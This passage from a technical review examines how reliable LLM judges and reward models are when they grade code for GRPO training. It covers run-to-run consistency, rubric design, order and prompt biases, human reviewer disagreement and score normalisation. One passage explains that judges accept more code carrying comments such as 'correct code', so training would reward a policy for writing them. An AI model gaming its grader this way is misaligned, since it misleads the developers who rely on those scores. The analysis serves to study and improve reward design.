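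The researchers ran the whole process three times on 27 of the pull requests with each of three models. The ICC for a single run was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.95 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.70 for a Qwen 3.6 model that they ran on their own hardware. If the variances are on the logarithmic scale used in the main analysis, a typical run differed from the average for its pull request by a factor of about 1.36 for Sonnet, 1.26 for DeepSeek and 1.75 for Qwen.

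Sonnet's runs varied more than DeepSeek's, but its ICC was slightly higher because its costs differed more between pull requests. The wide range of pull request sizes in the sample, from 1 changed line to 5,474, raised all three ICCs.

Software updates can't explain the Qwen result, because Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had fixed the versions of that model and of all 196 software packages used to run it. They could not check whether the two models hosted by outside companies had changed during the study. The three setups differed in too many ways to determine why Qwen varied most.

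In this study, one step could also decide the outcome of a run. The agents' search and reading tools initially had no limit on line length, and some generated files put everything on one line. The largest result contained 11.3 million characters. At least four sessions crashed because a tool's output no longer fit in the model's context, although a retry could finish normally if the agent happened not to make the same call. The researchers fixed the tools and collected the affected data again.

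### Why narrow criteria repeat better

A judge's answers to the yes/no questions in a rubric change much less often. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on their agent-written rubrics, using 100 criteria from each of two rubric writers (five criteria for each of 20 tasks). GPT-5 judged the same patch against each criterion five times. Only 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 got mixed answers, compared with 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. The difference suggests that stronger models write clearer criteria, but only 11 criteria in total got mixed answers.

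*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with rubrics written by human experts, found even higher stability. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 responses five times each, and its verdicts were unanimous for 99.2% of 510 rubric evaluations, or all but about four. The average kappa between runs was 0.98, so the agreement was not just a result of nearly every answer being yes.

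These responses were written answers to questions about a codebase, and patches may be harder to grade. Three experts had also checked every task, and the researchers removed rubric criteria that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

The wording of a criterion affects how much the judge has to interpret. In one example from Raghavendra and colleagues, a model without access to the repository wrote a criterion requiring the patch to target the code for relational operators (such as "less than") without touching unrelated operators. The judge has to work out which code is relevant and what counts as unrelated. After exploring the repository, the model wrote a criterion requiring the patch to add a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class, which the judge can check by looking for the method in the patch.

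A self-contained criterion also prevents one judgment from affecting another. A rubric fixes in advance how much a missing edge case counts compared with a confusing variable name. A judge that gives a single overall score has to weigh them itself, and it may weigh them differently each time it reads the code.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

The `visit_Compare` criterion also shows the danger of being too specific. If a patch fixes the bug correctly in another part of the code, the judge will answer no every time, so the verdict is repeatable but penalises a correct solution.

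Raghavendra and colleagues found signs of this when they graded the human-written patches that the projects had merged. All the patches passed the tests, but they averaged 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's. A recurring reason was that the rubrics were too strict about where the edits should go and how far they should extend. Some deductions may have been fair, since a merged patch can have flaws, but regrading would not reveal which ones were mistakes.

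*SWE Atlas* shows the same gap between consistency and correctness. Opus 4.5 agreed with its own earlier verdicts at a kappa of 0.98, but with human graders at 0.88 on a separate set of 200 verdicts. Three newer judges that graded the same responses agreed with one another at kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 over 1,306 verdicts. When two judges disagree about a yes/no criterion, at least one is wrong, even if each would repeat its own verdict.

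Consistency was an even poorer guide to accuracy on AXIOMBench. ICE-Score was the most repeatable judge, yet its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the human-checked scores. All the LLM judges were poor at separating polished programs from working programs that needed cleaning up, scoring between 0.05 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This matters particularly for maintainability, where a developer might take a steady score as evidence that the judge has found a real difference.

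### Reconciling the high and low figures

The rubric studies' percentages of unanimous yes/no answers are not directly comparable to the AXIOMBench experiment's ICC, which measures how much of the variance in a six-level score was stable. A small change in the judge's assessment changes a yes/no answer only near a single dividing line, but it can change a six-level score near any of five.

A rubric's total score can also be less stable than its individual criteria. Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 20 criteria per rubric. If each has a 2% chance of being unstable, independently of the others, about a third of rubrics would contain at least one unstable criterion (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). Qwen3-32B wrote about half as many criteria, but 9% of them were unstable, so under the same assumption about 61% of its rubrics would contain at least one. Grading the same code five times will also miss some unstable criteria.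 If the judge answers yes on a criterion nine times out of ten, it has a 59% chance of giving five identical answers.

The number of steps matters too, but its effect depends on when the judge takes them. CodeVisionary gathers information again every time it grades a program. With an agentic rubric, the agent does most of that work once, when it explores the repository and writes the criteria. The repeat experiment kept the finished rubric fixed, so it didn't measure any variation from writing a new one. That possible variation is another reason to use the same rubric for a whole GRPO group.

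Even a rare change in score can have a large effect within a group. If eight rollouts satisfy the same criteria, but the judge wrongly answers no on one criterion for one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, whatever the criterion's weight.

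## What besides the code changes the score?

Besides run error, a score can change when a developer rewords the prompt, swaps the order of two programs or renames a variable. Each of these edits tends to shift the score in the same direction every time. Whether the shift is an error depends on whether the goal is working code or maintainable code.

### Candidate order and single scores

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one right and one wrong in each pair. The tasks were to write a program for a competition problem, repair a faulty program, or write a unit test by working out the correct output for a given input. The judge read both answers without running any code and picked the better one, so guessing would score 50%.

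Average accuracy ranged from 52.9% for AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model for code, to 82.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that reason at length before answering did best. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 65.6%, while a Meta model nearly nine times as large and trained specifically as a judge scored 56.4%. These judges are more than a year old, so current ones probably score higher.

Jiang and colleagues showed the judges every pair of answers in both orders, and the order changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B favoured the first when judging new programs and the second when judging repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the least order bias.

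When a judge scores one program at a time, the order of the programs can't influence it, but it misses differences that it can detect side by side. When ten of the judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B scored the right program higher in 46.1% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and tied on the rest. Breaking the ties by coin flip would make it right 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it compared the programs directly. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the wrong program higher more often than the right one (31.5% of pairs against 21.1%), although it was right 67% of the time in direct comparisons.

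In GRPO, two rollouts with tied scores get the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing about which was better, but it also isn't pushed towards the worse one.

### One added note in the prompt

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the same pairs to test how much irrelevant remarks affect a judge's choice. The judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model accessed through an API. Each judge wrote its own solution, compared the two candidates with it, and chose the first or the second.

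The researchers then added eleven notes to the prompt, one at a time. One note said that the first candidate "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and that the second was hesitant. Others described the first as a refined revision, as the style 90% of developers preferred, as the work of a well-known model, or as longer and more detailed. The programs stayed the same, and the notes gave no evidence about which was correct. The researchers also tested a twelfth bias, position, by swapping the candidates.

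The table shows accuracy on code generation for three of the notes.

| Judge | Note about the first program | Right program first | Right program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Longer, more detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
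| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Longer, more detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

A note pushes the judge towards one position regardless of which program is there. Suppose the judge combines its evidence into a number that is positive when it favours the first program, and the confident-tone note adds 2 to that number.

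- If the first program is right and the evidence is +5, the total is +7. The judge was right anyway.
- If the first program is right but the evidence is −1, the total is +1. The note turns a wrong choice into a right one.
- If the second program is right and the evidence is −1, the total is again +1. The note turns a right choice into a wrong one.

This is why the same note raises accuracy in one column and lowers it in the other, while the average moves by less than three points. The note does not make the judge better at telling the programs apart. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was close to guessing even without a note. With the confident-tone note, it picked the first program about 92% of the time, whether that program was right or wrong.

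If this account is correct, notes should matter most when the evidence is weak, and the results fit that prediction. On code repair, when the right program came first, the "refined revision" note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 94% to 98% on easy pairs and from 43% to 62% on hard ones. When the right program came second, the note lowered accuracy on hard pairs from 55% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices on two pairs. On the hard pair, where the right program came first, the confident-tone note raised the probability of choosing it from 0.012 to 0.707.

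A note can have the opposite of its intended effect. Both Qwen judges were less likely to choose a program when a note described it as longer and more detailed. On test generation, a distracting note that credited the first answer with "rich formatting and engaging trivia" made Qwen3-4B choose the second answer more often. The model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 41.9% when the first answer was right and rose from 71.1% to 80.4% when the second was.

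The paper's most prominent figure is a fall from 77.46% to 62.51% in the GPT judge's accuracy on test generation. The introduction attributes this to the distracting note, but the results table gives 62.51% for the note naming a well-known model and 60.96% for the distracting one. Zhao and colleagues report GPT's accuracy only with the right answer first, so both notes were meant to favour the right answer but made the judge choose it less often.

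The GPT results have a more serious problem. In all twelve rows of the table, GPT's overall accuracy is 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's on code generation, 8.50 points above on repair and 19.03 points above on test generation. Two judges run separately would not differ by the same amount, to two decimal places, under every condition. Without an explanation for this pattern, the fall from 77.46% should not count as independent evidence about GPT.

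That leaves two small Qwen models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, gave a verdict in the required format only 44% of the time, and the accuracy figures exclude its other responses. The direction of the effects is still convincing because it reverses when the programs swap places, but it is uncertain how large the effects would be in a stronger judge.

Zhao and colleagues also ran each judge twice with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. Without a note, Qwen3-4B repeated its choice on 84% of code generation pairs, 91% of repair pairs and 71% of test generation pairs. The reported GPT figures were 85%, 93% and 70%. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its choice on only 59%, 66% and 50%, but the confident-tone note raised these figures to 86%, 87% and 81%. A judge that picked the first program with a probability of 0.92, regardless of the code, would repeat its choice 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²), so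 the note alone could account for the increase on code generation.

### Comments, names and unused functions

The developer controls the notes in the prompt, but the policy writes the comments and variable names. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such details affect judgments of correctness. The researchers took 200 correct and 200 incorrect human-written programs in each of five languages and removed the comments. They then made one change at a time, none of which affected what the program did. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided whether each program was correct, all running at temperature 0.

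These are GPT-4o's results for Python, with J calculated from the two acceptance rates:

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 0.48 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 0.45 |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 0.51 |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 |
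| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 0.43 |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 0.45 |

The acceptance rates vary much more than J does. Most of these changes make the judge more lenient or stricter towards all programs, with little effect on its ability to separate correct from incorrect ones. That would do limited harm if every program carried the same comment, but if only some do, their scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how they work.

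The effects were larger for some other judges. The "correct code" comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 17% to 42%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, one unused function raised acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 37% to 43%, and eight raised it to 53%. Across all judges and languages, however, a single unused function did not consistently raise or lower acceptance. Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding cut the average shift on incorrect programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but its accuracy on unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

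Moon and colleagues asked only about correctness. A judge of maintainability should penalise random names and unused functions, and their experiment doesn't show whether it would. The weakness isn't confined to the older models they used as judges. In the later conference version of their benchmark, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that all the judges they tested, including reasoning models, were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

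### The judge model and what it sees

Changing the judge can matter more than changing the prompt. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models the same yes/no criteria and the same records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,400 tokens. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracies on satisfied and on unsatisfied criteria, ranged from 61.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 89.4% for GPT-5.4. J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so these figures correspond to about 0.23 and 0.79.

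The judges also had different weaknesses. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate at judging whether the agent had done what the task asked, but ranked eighth overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% on those criteria and 72.1% on criteria about the agent's use of tools. Switching judges can therefore change which rollouts score highest, as well as the general level of the scores. Weaker judges were also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

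A judge's verdict also depends on how much of the answer it is given. Jiang and colleagues gave twelve judges the code without comments, the code with comments, or the coding model's full response, including its explanation. Average accuracy rose slightly with each addition, from 69.3% to 70.3% to 71.4%. RM-R1-32B gained nearly five points from the full response compared with uncommented code, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate with the commented code alone (82.0%) than with the full response (80.6%). An explanation can help a judge follow the program, but it also lets the policy make claims about its own work.

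### How often human reviewers disagree

Developers usually check a judge against human reviewers, but human reviewers can disagree widely with each other. In *VeeReview* (2026), human raters labelled the same 25 pull requests for how well the work was paired with verification. Their overall kappa was 0.154, and no pair of raters exceeded 0.184, while the study's minimum was 0.61. If there had been two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.154 would mean agreement on about 58% of the pull requests, compared with 50% by chance. The automated grader also missed its target for agreement with the raters, but because the raters disagreed so much, it is unclear how much of that was due to grader error.

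The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of 47 patches that their projects had already merged (95% confidence interval roughly 55% to 81%). This figure compares a new decision with the project's original one, and the conditions had changed because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks. METR split the patches between maintainers, so the figure doesn't show how often two people would disagree about the same patch.

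Many of the rejections were also close calls. On average, maintainers rated the merged patches 90% of the way to acceptable, and about 85% of the patches were rated at least 80%. Two reviewers may hold almost the same view of the code but give opposite verdicts because one wants one more change and the other accepts the patch as it stands.

METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rates. The method assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written patches about as often as good human ones, which is reasonable because METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

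Outside an experiment, reviewers usually know who wrote the code, which may affect their decisions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, describes a deletion in the crewAI project that maintainers merged when a human submitted it, although the same deletion from a bot account stalled awaiting approval. Across a set of shared repositories, people other than the author approved 35% of 1,059 agent pull requests and 53% of 953 human ones. The code differed between the two groups, so authorship may explain only part of that gap.

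Merge decisions also depend on who has permission to merge. In the airbyte repository, another person approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but the project merged 152 of the 162, mostly because people merged their own work. Agents got approval more often, for 72 of 169 pull requests, but the project merged only 71 of the 169. A judge tested against these outcomes would appear wrong whenever it failed to predict who could merge.

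Rejections are hard to interpret as well. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analysed 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents and manually inspected 717. Of the rejected ones, 33.1% had no visible reason for the decision, and only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Treating every rejection as evidence of bad code would therefore mislabel many patches.

### What a grader can be expected to agree with

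People agree much more when the question is narrow. Two groups of annotators who labelled Peng and colleagues' criteria agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81 across coding and research tasks. The researchers had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, which probably explains part of the high agreement. This kappa isn't directly comparable with the one in *VeeReview* because the tasks were different.

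Some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on the reviewer. If `largest(xs)` returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, a grader should mark it wrong even if three reviewers miss the bug. The answers to other questions depend on the project. A maintainer may reject a correct patch because the project avoids new dependencies, and a grader can reproduce that decision only if someone gives it the rule.

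Competent reviewers can also reasonably disagree. Suppose the task doesn't say what `largest([])` should do. One reviewer wants to keep Python's own error because it is familiar and needs no extra code, while another wants a check with a clearer message. Neither is wrong, and each might give the same verdict every time.

Suppose 60% of reviewers would accept a patch. Two reviewers chosen at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always accepted the patch would agree with a random reviewer 60% of the time, and no judge could do better. A low agreement rate can therefore be the highest possible, and a judge can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with one another by following the majority.

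Finding that limit requires several people to review the same patches. On questions like this one, a sensible target is the share of reviewers who would accept the patch, here 0.6, because a single accept or reject label would hide their disagreement.

### What reaches the reward in GRPO

A judge prompt that raises every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The effect of a label in the prompt naming the code's author should mostly cancel too, because the same policy wrote the whole group.

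The prompt's effect on ratings cancels out less reliably when the judge gives only a yes/no verdict. Suppose the judge accepts programs it rates at 7 or more, and two programs deserve ratings of 6.8 and 5.5. If the prompt raises both ratings by half a point, the judge accepts the first program instead of rejecting it, but still rejects the second. The two programs then receive different rewards.

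Order effects depend on how the developer arranges the comparisons. If one rollout always appears first, it gains or loses from its position every time. Randomising the order turns that bias into random noise, and showing each pair in both orders largely cancels the bias.

Comments, names and explanations differ between rollouts, so subtracting the group's average score does not remove their effects. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good programs, giving 6.5 to the three that contain the comment "correct code" and 6 to the other five. Because GRPO rescales the scores, those three get the same advantage as if only they had passed a test suite. The update makes the model more likely to write the comment, even though the comment did not improve the code.

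## What happens when scores fall in an ambiguous band?

An ambiguous band is a range of scores in which a judge can't reliably tell better code from worse. A judge may separate broken programs from polished ones almost perfectly and still put two decent programs in the wrong order a third of the time. The harm depends on how the training system uses the scores. If the pass mark falls inside the band, a small scoring error can change a program's result from pass to fail. GRPO rescales scores, so even a small gap between two programs can produce a full-strength update.

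### How bands arise

Vague labels are one cause of inconsistent scores. Many scales use descriptions such as "somewhat useful", which leave it unclear whether a correct function with poor variable names is "somewhat useful" or "useful". The judge has to decide on each reading, so the same function may get a 3 one time and a 4 the next.

Criteria can also conflict. Suppose a rubric rewards both small edits and handling unusual inputs. One patch changes three lines but crashes on an empty list, while another handles the empty list but changes twenty lines. If the two criteria have equal weight, the patches tie, and a judge that gives a single overall score has no rule for choosing between them.

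Some cases are borderline on any scale. Experienced programmers may disagree about whether a 40-line function reads better in one piece or split into four short helpers. If neither version is better, any difference between their scores is error.

When scores cluster together, an ambiguous band can form even if the answers clearly differ. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judges to rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 general prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often averaged above 8, but two of the stronger judges gave rejected answers averages between 7 and 8.

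Crowding makes ranking errors more likely. Suppose a judge squeezes programs with true qualities from 5 to 9 into scores from 7.5 to 8.5, while the noise between its runs keeps a standard deviation of 0.8. It would then score the best program above the worst only 81% of the time, whereas without the squeeze it would do so almost every time. Stretching the scores back out afterwards doesn't help, because that stretches the noise as well.

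### A scale defined by repair effort

AXIOM, the method Wang and colleagues used to build AXIOMBench, rates a program by the work it needs before it is ready for production, rather than with vague labels.

| Score | Does the program work? | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | None |
| 4 | Yes | Minor changes to improve code quality |
| 3 | Yes | Major restructuring to improve code quality |
| 2 | No | Minor changes to fix the behaviour |
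| 1 | No | Major restructuring to fix the behaviour |
| 0 | No | Rewriting it would be easier |

A minor change, such as adding a missing boundary check, leaves the program's structure alone, while major restructuring alters the control flow or logic. In the earlier `largest(xs)` task, `return max(xs + [0])` would score 2, because deleting `+ [0]` fixes it. A correct version with meaningless one-letter names would score 4.

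Annotators agreed closely when they used this scale, with a kappa of 0.967 on 196 programs. Ordinary code review would probably produce less agreement, because these annotators saw the test results, a list of the changes that had made each program worse, and a comparison with the clean version.

The judges got the same definitions without that help, and their scores were too low. Excluding programs paired with the wrong task, the human-checked scores averaged 2.94. ICE-Score running on DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, with an average of 2.36, or 19.9% too low. The other five combinations of judge and model were between 38.5% and 52.9% too low. A developer who set a cut-off of 3 to accept all working code would therefore reject some of it. Wang and colleagues advise against using raw cut-offs like this without first calibrating the judge.

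They suggest that the low scores come from training that rewards models for pointing out faults, but they didn't test this explanation. The programs may also contribute, since many in AXIOMBench contain deliberate defects. Girrbach and colleagues instead used ordinary answers to general prompts, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale.

If every score were too low by the same amount, the error would cancel in GRPO. But the lowest average score on AXIOMBench was 1.39 on a scale that starts at 0, which leaves little room to separate the weaker programs.

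The judges also struggled with the distinction the scale depends on. On a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.10 at telling programs that needed restructuring from those that needed minor changes. ICE-Score reached 0.35 to 0.40 at telling working programs from broken ones. The difference between a 2 and a 3 from these judges is therefore somewhat informative, but the differences between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 mean very little. Defining the scores precisely made them easier to interpret but didn't enable the judges to apply the definitions.

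### The same judge near a pass mark and far from it

Suppose a judge has no fixed error and its run noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. The pass mark is 7.

| True quality | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 6.8 | 40% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 7.2 | 60% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 9 | 99% |

For programs at 5 and 9, the verdict is right 99% of the time, and J, which measures how much information a verdict carries, is 0.99. For programs at 6.8 and 7.2, the verdict is right only 60% of the time, and J is 0.20. The judge's noise is the same in both cases, but its verdicts are much less reliable near the pass mark. Its accuracy on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many of the test programs lie near that mark.

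Regrading narrows the band slowly. Averaging four gradings halves the noise, but a program at 6.8 still passes 31% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% would require averaging 44 gradings.

Replacing the pass mark with raw scores helps very little inside the band. For programs at 6.8 and 7.2, raw scores rank the better one first 64% of the time, compared with 60% for pass/fail verdicts with ties broken by a coin flip.

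Raw scores help much more away from the pass mark, because pass/fail verdicts discard real differences between programs on the same side of it. For example, two programs at 7.8 and 9 both usually pass, so their verdicts tie 84% of the time. Their raw scores put the better one first 86% of the time.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

Using raw scores creates a different problem because a judge might, by chance, give one of eight equally good rollouts an 8 and the other seven a 7.

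- The group mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331.
- The rollout with the 8 gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ +2.65.
- Each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

If the odd score had been 7.1, the gap and the standard deviation would both be ten times smaller, and the advantage would again be +2.65. When one rollout in a group of G scores higher than the others and the others are tied, its advantage is always √(G − 1). *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. The advantages are then +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap.

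Pass/fail rewards limit this effect. If eight rollouts include at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation of the rewards is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it treats all such groups roughly alike. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that fractional rewards can behave differently. The reward for recommending an item depended on how many people had named it, and matching one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as matching all 40.

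With that reward, one model's training diverged after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the researchers added a length control, and dividing within each group helped at that size. The paper therefore describes the amplification as a worst case rather than a typical result.

### What changes without the division

Some variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so larger score gaps produce larger updates.

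| Scores in the group | Top rollout's advantage with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 7s and one 7.1 | +2.65 | +0.09 |
| Seven 7s and one 8 | +2.65 | +0.88 |
| Seven 3s and one 9 | +2.65 | +5.25 |
| Seven test failures (0) and one pass (1) | +2.65 | +0.88 |

A six-point gap now counts 60 times as much as a gap of 0.1. The last row shows a side effect that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Without the division, a rare pass in a group of eight gets an advantage nearly three times smaller.

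Dropping the division doesn't correct wrong comparisons inside a group, because dividing by a positive number never changes an advantage's sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models each rollout's observed distance from the group mean as its true distance plus random error. In a group with four rollouts with true scores of 6.8 and four with true scores of 7.2, run noise of 0.8 would give each rollout's advantage the correct sign about 61% of the time, with or without the division.

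Removing the division helps because it gives ambiguous groups less weight than clear ones. Suppose run noise still has a standard deviation of 0.8, and true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 2 in another. With the division, both groups count equally, and noise makes up 43% of the combined variance in their advantages. Without it, the clearer group counts for more, and the noise share falls to 23%.

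*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same argument and tests it with a reward model on everyday chat prompts. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one chat benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing benchmark. It made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers trained only one chat model per setting, another language model judged the chat results, and none of the tasks involved code.

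Removing the division also makes a task's influence depend on how widely its rubric spreads scores. If one task's scores span 0.8 and another's span 0.2, the first task has four times the influence, even if its rollouts don't differ more in quality.

### When every rollout gets the same score

The opposite failure occurs when a judge gives all eight rollouts a 7. The policy then learns nothing from the group, even though the developer paid for eight gradings. If the training system adds the judge's score to a test result, only the test results affect the update.

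The format of the verdict affects how often this happens. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true/false marks for each rubric criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with no coding tasks, using GRPO with groups of eight and two different judges.

With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs of rollouts in a group tied, and all eight rollouts got the same reward in 2.6% to 8.4% of groups. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of groups with identical rewards in seven.

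Asking for all the verdicts in one call usually made ties more common. In the worst case, with the smaller judge on scientific questions, the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%.

Fewer ties led to somewhat better policies. Ratings gave the higher test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, but if the two formats were equally good, ratings would still win 10 or more about 23% of the time. The advantage was clearer with the larger judge, where ratings won seven of eight comparisons, compared with three of eight with the smaller one.

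Ratings did not make the judges consistently more accurate. With the larger judge, measured accuracy fell in all four settings, even though the policies usually improved. The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't strictly comparable, because a rating earns partial credit for a near miss. Finer verdicts may still help training by breaking ties, even if each one is slightly less accurate.

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) went further and broke ties by adding small random amounts, averaging zero, to exact rewards, mainly on maths problems. On average, models trained this way roughly matched ordinary GRPO in a tenth of the steps and performed 4% better after a similar number of steps. The researchers attribute these gains to steadier updates and wider exploration.

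This result is surprising because GRPO enlarges even tiny noise in a tied group into a full-strength update in a random direction. Wei and colleagues drew fresh noise for every rollout, unrelated to its content, so these random pushes tended to cancel over many updates. A noisy judge could still do harm, because its fixed errors depend on the content and keep pushing the model in the same direction.

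### Two reward models with nearly equal selection gains

A reward model such as SWE-RM gives continuous scores, so it almost never produces ties. Small differences between scores then have a large influence on training, and they need to be right across the whole group. This probably helps explain the earlier comparison by Shum and colleagues, in which two reward models were about equally good at picking the best attempt but differed on two other measures. Training ran smoothly with the first model and collapsed with the second.

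The first measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen solved attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The first model's AUC was 0.095 higher, so it put nearly ten more of every hundred such pairs in the right order.

The second is calibration, which is how well the scores match actual success rates. Among all attempts that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.7, about 70% are solved. To measure calibration, Shum and colleagues sorted the attempts into ten bins by score and calculated:

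calibration error = sum over bins of (share of attempts in the bin) × |average score − share solved|

Suppose a model scores half the attempts at 0.9, and 60% of those are solved. It scores the other half at 0.2, and 10% of those are solved. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. The second model's error was about three times the first's.

Scores can be poorly calibrated even when they rank attempts well. In a separate experiment, Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of solved to unsolved attempts in the training data. Changing it from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778.

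Shum and colleagues argue that both calibration and ordering matter for training, but their mathematical argument uses the raw score as the reward. GRPO rescales the scores, which removes some kinds of miscalibration. For example, halving every score would worsen a model's calibration but leave the advantages unchanged. Rescaling does not correct poor ordering, which is therefore the more likely cause of the collapse.

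The comparison can't settle this, because the two models also differed in their training data. The first was trained on a mixture of sources and coding models, with two solved attempts for each unsolved one, and the second on a single source, with one solved attempt for every four unsolved. Their AUC also pools attempts at different tasks, so it may partly reflect which tasks are easy. An AUC calculated separately for each task would be closer to what GRPO uses.

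### Adding a model's score to the test results

The later training runs used the finished SWE-RM. One policy learned from tests alone and another from a combined reward:

- A solved task earned 1 plus SWE-RM's score.
- A failed attempt earned only SWE-RM's score.
- An unfinished attempt earned SWE-RM's score minus 0.5.

SWE-RM's score lies between 0 and 1, so it could never lift an unsolved attempt above a solved one. It could only reorder attempts within the solved or unsolved set, for example by ranking an unfinished attempt with a high score above a failed attempt with a low one. This limits the damage from a bad score, except in a group where every attempt fails. The policy would learn nothing from such a group without SWE-RM, whose small score differences produce full-strength updates. AUC doesn't measure how good those updates are, because it compares solved attempts with unsolved ones,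 not failures with each other.

The combined reward still helped. The policy trained with it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained with tests alone. The difference is 15 tasks out of 500, and chance could explain much of it. However, the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. SWE-RM alone improved the policy quickly at first but did less well later in training.

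Shum and colleagues trained a weaker reward model on only 5,000 examples and used it as the reward. Its selection gains were comparable, but its AUC was lower and its calibration worse. The policy trained with this reward scored 15.0% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, against 30.0% for the policy trained on tests alone.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from combining a model's score with test results. One model writes a plan, and a second, fixed model writes the program from it. A reward model rates the plan on five qualities. The training system then multiplies this rating by the measured change in the second model's success rate when it receives the plan, so a polished plan that doesn't help earns nothing extra.

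This raised average scores on four code benchmarks by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points for three models, compared with training on test results alone. The gain may come from extra test feedback to the policy rather than from the reward model, because measuring whether a plan helps requires running more programs.

### Remedies for ambiguous bands

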